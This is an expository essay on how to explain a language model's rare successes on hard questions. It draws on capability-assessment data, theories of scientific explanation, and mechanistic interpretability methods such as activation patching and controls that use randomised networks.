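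The assessor was also trained on one recorded result per question, so it predicts the success rate across questions with similar levels. Only rerunning the model on a particular input can show whether success is also rare on that input.

Better discrimination can help if it picks out a class in which success was likely, but the feature that defines the class may not be what helped the model. Zhou and colleagues also tried an assessor that represents each question by averaging numerical codes for its words. Its AUROC was 0.805 on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks it fell to 0.480, slightly worse than guessing, and to 0.398 for GPT-4o. The words correlated with success on the old benchmarks, but the correlation didn't hold on the new ones.

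### Other explanations and how to test them

**The grade may be wrong.** Zhou and colleagues used two models as graders and removed about 12% of the remaining questions because the graders did not clearly agree about GPT-4o's answers. They then checked 100 grades by hand and found 98 correct. That is accurate enough for estimating an average, but grading errors matter much more when successes are rare. If a model had 40 recorded successes on 1,000 questions, and 2% of wrong answers were graded as correct, about 20 of those successes would be mistakes. With only 100 grades checked, the true error rate could also be as high as about 7%. The remedy is to regrade the success being explained, by hand or with a formal checker, and to confirm that the answer key is right.

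Confirming that an answer key is correct can be difficult. A researcher examined 50 questions that GPT-4o had flagged as probably having a wrong key, and agreed in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and couldn't tell in 62%.

**The question may be easier than its rating.** In the invented example, correcting the second demand from level 4 to level 3 would raise the predicted success rate from 4% to 17%, and correcting it to level 2 would raise the rate to 50%. To check the rating, several people could rate the question again without knowing whether the model solved it. But the levels are loosely based on how many people could answer, so even a rating that is right for people may be wrong for a model. The researcher should also test the model on new questions of the same kind for this reason.

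The model may have guessed. Suppose it knows the answer to 4% of the questions in a four-option test and picks at random on the rest. It will score 28%, and about 86% of its correct answers will be guesses. Asking the same questions without the options tests for this. If a model answers a four-option question correctly only 4% of the time, simple guessing can't fully explain its answers, because guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so a wrong option must be attracting most of them.

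ADeLe's ability curves do not separately account for guessing. Only the assessor does, through its unguessability score, which was the second most useful of its 19 inputs. Zhou and colleagues also report that an assessor using only unguessability, atypicality and volume predicts success fairly well. A good prediction may therefore depend largely on a question's format, familiarity and length, and provide little evidence about reasoning.

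The model may have seen the answer in its training data. This can explain a success, but the success is then poor evidence of a wider ability. To check for this, a researcher can use problems published after the model's training ended, or change the numbers in the original problem. If the model still gives the original answer to the changed problem, it has probably memorised that answer.

An atypicality rating is weaker evidence than either test. GPT-4o solved 98% of a collection of SAT questions, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the very high scores on this collection to the questions' familiarity. But the questions' average atypicality was 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 5, which is not especially low, and GPT-4o assigned the ratings without access to other models' training data.

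**The model may have used a shortcut.** Suppose a problem mentions the numbers 3 and 4, and the correct method gives 12. A model that multiplies any two numbers it sees would also answer 12. We could tell which method the model used by changing the numbers so that the two methods give different answers. Evidence from inside the model can also reveal a shortcut, but this test needs only inputs and outputs.

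A model may usually fail a long task even if it usually gets each part right. Zhou and colleagues describe an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every answer is right. A model that gets each sum right about 72% of the time, independently, will complete the exercise only 4% of the time. When it succeeds, it has not done anything it usually fails to do on a single sum. Testing it on the sums separately would show this.

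**The model may have an ability that it shows only sometimes.** In most runs, it may misread the task, choose a poor method or run out of space. If so, some change in the instructions or settings should raise the success rate without giving away the answer. Reruns alone would show that success is intermittent, but not why.

These explanations can be true together. A model may recognise a familiar problem, remember part of its solution and work out the rest. Ruling out guessing, for example, doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to the answer.

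### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can reach a correct answer through faulty working, for example by making two sign errors that cancel. The explanation of that success includes both errors, and it gives no reason to expect the model to succeed on the next problem.

Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose CoT-Pass@K, a stricter version of pass@k that counts a run as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. On competition mathematics, a model without reinforcement learning could match a trained version on ordinary pass@k when both had enough attempts. The trained version kept its advantage on CoT-Pass@K, which suggests that many of the untrained model's extra successes did not come from sound reasoning.

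When success is rare, the chance of getting a right answer can be much higher than the chance of getting one with sound working. Suppose 4% of runs end in the right answer, but only a quarter of those contain sound working. In 100 runs, the chance of at least one right answer is about 98%, while the chance of at least one right answer with sound working is about 63%.

The stricter measure depends on who judges the working, and Wen and colleagues used another language model. A judge may miss an error or object to a harmless one. Even correct working may not show what produced the answer, because people are poor at telling from a transcript which sentences mattered. If the model solves several variants of the problem, that is better evidence that its method works. Resampling gives better evidence that a particular step helped.

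### Whether an ability explains a success

Saying that a model solved a problem because it has the ability to solve such problems can explain nothing. A doctor in a play by Molière gives this kind of explanation when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means a power to cause sleep. An ADeLe ability summarises past successes and failures, so it may seem only to redescribe what needs explaining.

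Explaining a success by an ability is not empty if the evidence for the ability comes from other questions. A measured ability in logical reasoning predicts results on thousands of questions with different subjects and wording, and any of those predictions could be wrong. For instance, Zhou and colleagues use the abilities of DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B to explain why it scored 90.5% on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on another. Its quantitative ability is 4.5. Typical questions in the first benchmark demand level 2, while those in the second demand levels around 4 and sometimes 5 on several scales. This explanation is informative because the two benchmarks could have had the same demands.

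A model's abilities can explain why it does better on one set of questions than on another, but they stay the same while it makes 2,000 attempts at one problem. Explaining why 80 of those attempts succeeded and 1,920 failed therefore requires something that varied between the attempts.

On Woodward's view, an ability too low to make success likely can still explain a rare success, by comparison with not having the ability. In the invented example, a model with a second ability of 2 had a 4% chance on the level 4 question. By the same rule, a model with an ability of 0 would have had about a 0.16% chance. If the two models differed in no other relevant way, the probability that the extra ability was necessary for the success is at least 96%.

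Linguists and psychologists distinguish between competence and performance. Noam Chomsky used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for its actual use, which also depends on factors such as memory and attention. A tired speaker may make a grammatical mistake without having forgotten the grammar. Similarly, a model may fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability a question is supposed to test.

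The ADeLe experiments probably include failures that don't reflect a lack of ability. The two oldest OpenAI models often repeated the question instead of answering it, so they failed even very easy questions. Most models could write at most 2,000 tokens, while the reasoning models could write 16,384. A model that needed more tokens than its limit would have failed even if it could otherwise have solved the problem, which would have made its measured ability too low.

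The distinction between competence and performance lets us explain a rare success as one of the few occasions when nothing stopped the model from using an ability it has. But someone who attributes every success to competence and every failure to performance can credit a model with any ability. The explanation is worth taking seriously only if it names the obstacle, such as a length limit, and if removing that obstacle makes success more common.

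*What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) offers an account that leads to a similar test. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The word is in quotation marks because the account doesn't assume that a model has intentions like a person's. On this account, one success in 25 attempts isn't reliable enough to establish a capability, but the 24 failures don't rule one out, because the model may not have been "trying" to do the task in those attempts.

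Suppose that telling a model to look for a substitution raises its success rate on a kind of problem from 4% to 90%. The model then seems able to solve such problems but rarely starts in the right way, and its rare successes without the instruction are runs in which it looked for a substitution anyway. If no reasonable instruction raises the rate much above 4%, the model lacks the capability by this standard, so the capability can't explain the successes. The standard depends heavily on which instructions count as reasonable, because one that contains most of the solution would make almost any model reliable.

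Even a low success rate can be far above chance, which seems enough for ability in a looser sense. But saying that the model can sometimes solve the problem only restates the fact that needs explaining. An explanation would have to identify the more general abilities the problem draws on and show that the model also uses them on other problems.

### Standards for explaining a rare success

The standards below are an inference from these cases. Zhou and colleagues do not propose standards for explaining a success that their assessor rated as unlikely.

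The explanation should first establish that the success was real and rare. This means regrading the answer and checking the predicted low success rate against new results that exclude the original success. It should also specify what the success is being compared with. For example, "the model can reason about graphs" may explain why this model solved a problem that another never solves, but not why its third attempt succeeded and its fourth failed.

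The factor an explanation cites must make a difference in a new test. If the explanation cites an ability, the test is a set of unfamiliar questions with similar demands, in a format that makes guessing and shortcuts ineffective. Suppose a model with a predicted success rate of 4% solves 10 of 50 such questions. If the prediction were right, a score that high would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The assessor had therefore underestimated the model on questions of this kind, and the original success was less exceptional than it seemed. If the model solves only two of the 50, the low prediction stands, and the researcher has to look for what was different about the successful run.

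If that search finds nothing, the researcher can report that the model had a small chance of success and happened to succeed this time. Attributing the success to an ability would be a mistake if the success is the only evidence for that ability.

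## What a mechanistic explanation must show

Behavioural tests can show that a model solves a kind of problem more often than anyone predicted, but two models that pass the same tests may work differently inside. A mechanistic explanation identifies the model's internal components and shows how they interact to produce the answer.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, other components transform it, and the last layer gives every possible next token a score. Researchers can read and change any of these numbers.

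### What counts as mechanistic

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, say that a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what each part can do, how the parts affect one another, and how this organisation produces the phenomenon. Saying that a model "predicts the next token" or "multiplies matrices" doesn't qualify, because it only restates the model's behaviour.

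Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must make predictions that a test could prove wrong. It must refer to things that exist in the model, which rules out claims like "the aether" pushing a pen off a desk. It must trace the causes step by step without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" fails this condition, although tungsten is real. It must also concern the model itself and not the sampler, the tools or the surrounding software, which belong to what they call the system.

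This last condition limits what a mechanism can explain about a rare success. The mechanism can explain why the model gave "substitute" a probability of 5%, but not why the sampler drew that token. Since the sampler acts at every token, no explanation of the model alone can cover a whole run. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this limit. They also regard the field's focus on the model as a historical accident, so a mechanistic explanation of the whole system, including the sampler, is possible in principle.

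Researchers also use "mechanistic" more loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word, two for kinds of method and two for communities of researchers. Under the narrow technical definition, a mechanistic study must make causal claims about a model's internal representations. Under the broad one, any study of the internals counts. A finding that a certain neuron is more active in successful runs than in failed ones is mechanistic only in the broad sense, because the neuron's activity may accompany success without causing it.

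Some researchers want the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe show how demanding this is using the example of induction heads, a kind of attention head that continues repeated patterns. Given "ABABA", these heads find an earlier "A" and attend to the token after it, which helps the model predict "B". A complete account would also have to show how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns what the heads find into a prediction. To explain a rare success, a partial path seems enough if it includes the part that caused the model to succeed where it usually fails.

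### Activation patching

The usual way to test a causal claim about a component is activation patching. Millière and Buckner describe it in three steps:

1. Run the model on an original input, such as "The capital of France is", and save its activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run it on an alternative input that changes the answer, such as "The capital of Germany is". The model answers "Berlin".
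3. Run the alternative input again, but replace the activations of one component with those saved from the original. Measure how far the answer moves towards "Paris".

The measure may be the probability of "Paris" or the difference between the scores for "Paris" and "Berlin". Suppose that "Paris" scores 4 points higher than "Berlin" on the original input and 6 points lower on the alternative. If patching one attention head brings the difference to −1, the patch has closed half of the gap:

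```
(−1 − (−6)) / (4 − (−6))  =  5/10  =  50%
```

The researcher repeats the third step for many components. The components that matter and the connections between them form a candidate circuit. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour.

Patching is an intervention, so it can satisfy Woodward's what-if condition. Other ways of looking inside a model often don't. For example, a probe, which is a separate program trained to read some property from the activations, can find information that the model doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. A good enough instrument might succeed, even though the pond doesn't use the word for anything. Ablation, which switches a component off, is also an intervention, but many neurons take part in several unrelated computations, so switching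 one off can disrupt more than the researcher intended.

Patching can also test explanations such as "the run succeeded because the model noticed that the problem was symmetric". Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, removing that information must make the model do worse, and it must be possible to make the model misrepresent the property. To test the third criterion here, a researcher would patch the activations from the successful run into a run on a problem that isn't symmetric and see whether the model then treats it as symmetric.

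### Railton's model and Salmon's later account

In 1978, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed an account of explanation that fits language models well. One of his examples was a uranium nucleus that emits a particle. The explanation derives from quantum theory the chance that a nucleus in certain conditions will decay, states that this nucleus was in those conditions, and concludes that it had that chance of decaying. It then adds, as a separate remark, that the nucleus did decay. The premises aren't meant to show that the decay was to be expected, so the explanation works however small the chance was.

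For a language model, the first part of such an explanation can be exact. At temperature *T*, the model turns the score *z* of each token into a probability by the formula

```
p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / (sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j / T))
```

In the earlier example, the model gave "expand" a probability of 90% and "substitute" 5%. At temperature 1, this means that "expand" scored about 2.9 points higher. If some component had raised the score of "substitute" by 1 point, its probability would have been about 12.5%. A researcher who knows what each component adds to the score can therefore say what the 5% depends on. In Railton's form, the explanation is:

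```
The network turns this text into a 5% probability for "substitute".
This run had reached this text.
So this run had a 5% chance of continuing with "substitute".
(It did continue that way.)
```

This improves on Salmon's list of relevant factors, which gives the probabilities without deriving them. Woodward could accept every line except the one in brackets, which he would call unexplained. On both views, researchers should look for the same thing inside the model, but the views differ on whether finding it explains the single draw.

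In the causal-mechanical model that Salmon developed later, an explanation traces the processes and interactions that lead to an event. A causal process can carry a mark. For example, a scuff on a baseball stays as the ball flies, whereas a change to the edge of a moving shadow disappears unless somebody keeps making it. Two processes interact when they meet and both change, as when two cars collide.

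Patching resembles marking a process, because the researcher changes an activation and follows the change through later layers. But showing that a path carries information isn't enough to show that the information helped the model succeed. Christopher Hitchcock raised a similar problem for Salmon. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a cue ball carries both momentum and blue chalk to the ball it hits through the same unbroken process, but only the momentum explains how the second ball moves. Similarly, information about a user's name may travel through the same attention heads as information about the mathematics without helping the model solve the problem.

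Salmon conceded this in 1997. He concluded that an explanation needs both statistical relevance and a connecting process. According to the encyclopedia, combining them may not solve the problem, because different causal structures can produce the same statistics. This objection is weaker for language models, because researchers can change one thing at a time and don't have to rely on statistics from undisturbed runs.

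### Whether a full replay explains the success

Railton intended his account of explanation for truly random events, but the weights, the prompt and the random draws used in sampling together determine a language model's output, apart from rounding differences. Replaying the successful run with all of these fixed therefore meets even the strictest version of Hempel's requirement that an explanation make the outcome highly probable.

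In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess something close to such a replay, the complete record of a network's computation on one input. They call it the "straightforward explanation". It meets all four of their conditions for a mechanistic explanation and even amounts to a formal proof that the network produces that output. They then grade it on *explanatory virtues*, which are features that give us reason to prefer one explanation to another:

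| Virtue | Meaning | Complete record |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fits the known data | Yes |
| Consistency | Contains no contradictions | Yes |
| Falsifiability | Makes testable predictions | Yes |
| Simplicity | Is short or compressed | No |
| Unification | Connects different observations | No |
| Fruitfulness | Leads to new predictions | No |
| Hard to vary | Can't be changed without loss | No |
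| Lawfulness | Uses general principles | No |

They consider it most important that an explanation be simple, fruitful and hard to vary, and the record is none of these. Millière and Buckner likewise say that a complete mathematical description of a language model would by itself be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context.

A rough calculation shows that most of the information in a replay is irrelevant to explaining why the run succeeded. Learning that a run with a 4% chance of success succeeded provides about 4.6 bits of information, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to pick out one possibility in 25. If each token of a 3,000-token run takes half a bit on average, specifying the whole text takes 1,500 bits. The other 1,495 or so only identify which of the many possible successful runs this was.

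The encyclopedia makes a similar point about a gas expanding into a larger container. A record of every molecule's path would leave out that almost any other starting arrangement would have led to the same final pressure. A replay of run 37 likewise doesn't show that the other 79 successful runs had different texts, or what most of them had in common.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi value the virtues as signs that an explanation is true, but we already know that the record is true. Its low marks must therefore count against it for another reason, presumably that it gives little understanding. This is a reasonable extension of their view, since they link understanding to compression.

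Their definition of "hard to vary" is more useful, because it suggests how to turn a replay into something better. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

```
log P(data | E) − complexity of E
```

Suppose the only data to explain is that the run succeeded. Most of the draws in the replay made only harmless differences in wording, so leaving them out shortens the explanation without making success much less likely. Success would be far less likely without the draw that began the substitution. A researcher who keeps removing whatever makes little difference will therefore end up with a short explanation that includes the substitution.

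A method called compact proofs applies a similar trade-off to whole sets of inputs. It converts an explanation into a mathematical guarantee that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running the model on every input gives a tight guarantee but takes a lot of computation. A good mechanistic explanation should allow a shorter proof without weakening the guarantee much. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

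### When runs on the same input differ

Suppose one run on a problem succeeds and another fails, and their texts are the same up to a certain token. The network's activations are then also the same up to that token, except for rounding. The runs first differ when the sampler picks a different token for each, so comparing their activations before that point can't show why one succeeded.

The mechanism can explain why the helpful step was as probable as it was, and why success became likely after it. To study the step's probability, a researcher can stop the run just before the substitution and patch or switch off components there. A single pass through the network gives the exact probability of the next token, so this part needs no sampling. If the substitution can begin with several different tokens, the researcher has to add up their probabilities.

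In the 2,000-run example, suppose switching off one component reduces the chance of the substitution from 5% to 0.5%. If the success rates with and without the substitution stay the same, the overall success rate falls from 4% to about 1.3%. The component would then help explain why the model could solve the problem at all. But the researcher has to check the overall rate by sampling new runs, because the component may also affect later steps.

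To explain why success became likely after the model introduced the new variable, the researcher looks for components that use the variable in the rest of the working. The researcher can then switch off these components and resample to test whether the higher success rate depends on them. If the rate drops from 60% to 10%, the components probably account for much of the increase.

Some models also do part of their reasoning in activations without writing it as text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites recent findings, some from 2026, that these hidden steps often don't cause the answers they seem to explain. A researcher therefore needs to intervene on hidden steps as well as written ones.

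### When similar inputs have different outcomes

At temperature 0, a difference between two outcomes can't come from random sampling. Suppose a model attempts 25 versions of a problem that differ only in one number, and solves only the version in which that number is 144. The explanation must identify something that this input triggers and the other 24 don't, so a circuit that works the same way on all 25 can't be the whole explanation.

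Patching suits this case well because the solved version can serve as the original input and an unsolved one as the alternative. Suppose patching one component makes the model solve the other versions too, and this component responds strongly to perfect squares. The hypothesis is then that the model found the solution because it recognised 144 as 12². If so, the model should succeed when the number is 169 and fail when it is 145. It should also fail on the original version if the researcher replaces that component's activations with those from an unsolved version.

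Older experiments on grammar have a similar form. Millière and Buckner report that Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe to find activations related to whether a subject is singular or plural. Modifying those activations made a language model better at choosing the matching verb.

Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) studied the same task in BERT, an early language model from Google, using sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. They trained probes to detect whether a word is inside the clause, then changed the model's activations to represent the verb either wrongly as inside the clause or more strongly as outside it. If the model uses this information, the first change should cause more errors and the second fewer. Millière and Buckner present the result as confirming that the information has a causal effect.

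These experiments changed something inside a model and showed that this changed how often it succeeded, which is what an explanation of a rare success requires. But they measured error rates over many sentences on a simple task. A method that raises average accuracy may be unrelated to why the model unexpectedly got a few sentences right.

### Why a circuit for the average case may miss the exception

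Researchers call a circuit *faithful* if it behaves like the full model when they switch off the rest of the model. They usually average this over a whole set of inputs, and the average can be high even if the circuit reproduces none of the model's rare successes. For example, if a model solves 40 of 1,000 similar problems, a circuit that fails on all 1,000 still matches the model's result on 960 of them, or 96%. Researchers who want to explain rare successes therefore need to report faithfulness on those successes separately.

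Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer, so matching the model's outputs is not enough. Their test would expose a circuit that reaches the right answer differently from the model. But they too define faithfulness over a set of inputs, so a circuit can score well on their measure and still be wrong about a few of those inputs.

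Another problem is that a network may have several ways to produce the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input *X* is 0 or 1, two components *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Keeping only *A* and setting *B* to 0 reproduces the output perfectly, as does keeping only *B* or keeping both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between *A* and *B*, because they are equally small.

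Further interventions can show which circuit is correct. If a researcher sets *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the full model outputs 1, but a circuit containing only *B* predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 rules out the circuit containing only *A* in the same way. Only the circuit with both components matches the full model every time.

When *X* is 1, however, switching off either *A* or *B* alone leaves the output unchanged, while switching off both changes it. If a rare success came about in this way, testing the components one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Testing them in pairs would reveal the pattern, but a model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, so the researcher needs some idea of which pairs to test.

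Real networks show similar behaviour. In the hydra effect, a model continues to do a task after researchers switch off a component that seemed important, because other components make up for the loss. A backup of this kind might be responsible for the rare successes. If the usual method fails on a problem and a weaker one occasionally works, a circuit that researchers found on ordinary problems would describe the method that failed.

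Researchers can also reach conflicting conclusions about the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two groups that proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model on the same task, although each explanation had seemed valid. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that minor choices in an experiment can change which circuit a method finds. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one.

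### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

That paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the neuroscientists had tested many small regions without allowing for some passing by chance.

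If a researcher compares 1,000 components of a language model between successful and failed runs and accepts any difference with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 50 components will pass even if none matters. Stricter thresholds solve this problem, but they don't help when a method finds real patterns in a network that has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing the trained network with copies whose weights are random. The researcher applies the same method to the real network and to *B* random ones, scores how well each explanation fits, and calculates

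```
p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)
```

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is just under 0.01.

In the first of the paper's three experiments, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations, and did much better than guessing at every layer. But probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT also did well, and probes on the trained network were not significantly better at any layer.

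A second experiment tested whether probes could identify nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Only the middle layers of the trained network beat the random ones. A random network can do well here because much of the information is in the words themselves.

In the third, probes on a small model, Pythia-160M, predicted where places are from their names. This time the researchers kept the model's learned word representations and randomised only the later layers. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones, which is evidence that training had added something.

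All three experiments used probes, so they don't show how often activation patching goes wrong. But the paper also cites studies in which methods for finding circuits and other causal explanations produced plausible results for random networks. Methods that use interventions can therefore still produce false findings.

A fully random network is too easy a comparison for a rare success, because it would hardly ever solve the problem. The paper lists other controls, including shuffled labels and partly trained versions of the model. Suppose a researcher searches for the component that most distinguishes one successful run from 100 failed ones. Some component will always rank first, so as a control the researcher can treat each failed run in turn as if it were the success and repeat the search. If 30 of the 100 failures produce a component that stands out at least as much, the formula gives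 31/101, or about 31%, and the finding is very weak evidence.

### Standards for explaining a rare success mechanistically

The standards that follow are an inference from these arguments and experiments. None of the works discussed here proposes them for rare successes.

A mechanistic explanation should make clear which fact it explains. If the successful run differed from failed ones only in its random draws, the explanation can cover how likely the model was to take the helpful step and how likely it was to succeed afterward, but it should attribute the draw itself to the sampler. If the model ran without sampling and solved one input but failed on similar ones, the explanation should identify something that happened inside the model only on the solved input.

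Researchers should test a proposed mechanism by intervening on the successful run itself, or on new runs that start from the same text. Switching the mechanism off should make success less likely, and activating it in comparable failures should make success more likely. Researchers should measure the change in success rate, because a component can raise the score of one token without helping the model reach the answer. If switching the mechanism off has no effect, they should check whether a backup mechanism took over before concluding that the original played no part.

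The same analysis should find much less when the researcher applies it to failures labelled as successes. The explanation should also predict results on inputs that were not used to find it, and the researcher should report how many of the model's other rare successes it explains. A mechanism that accounts for only one success may be real, but coincidence is hard to rule out from a single case.
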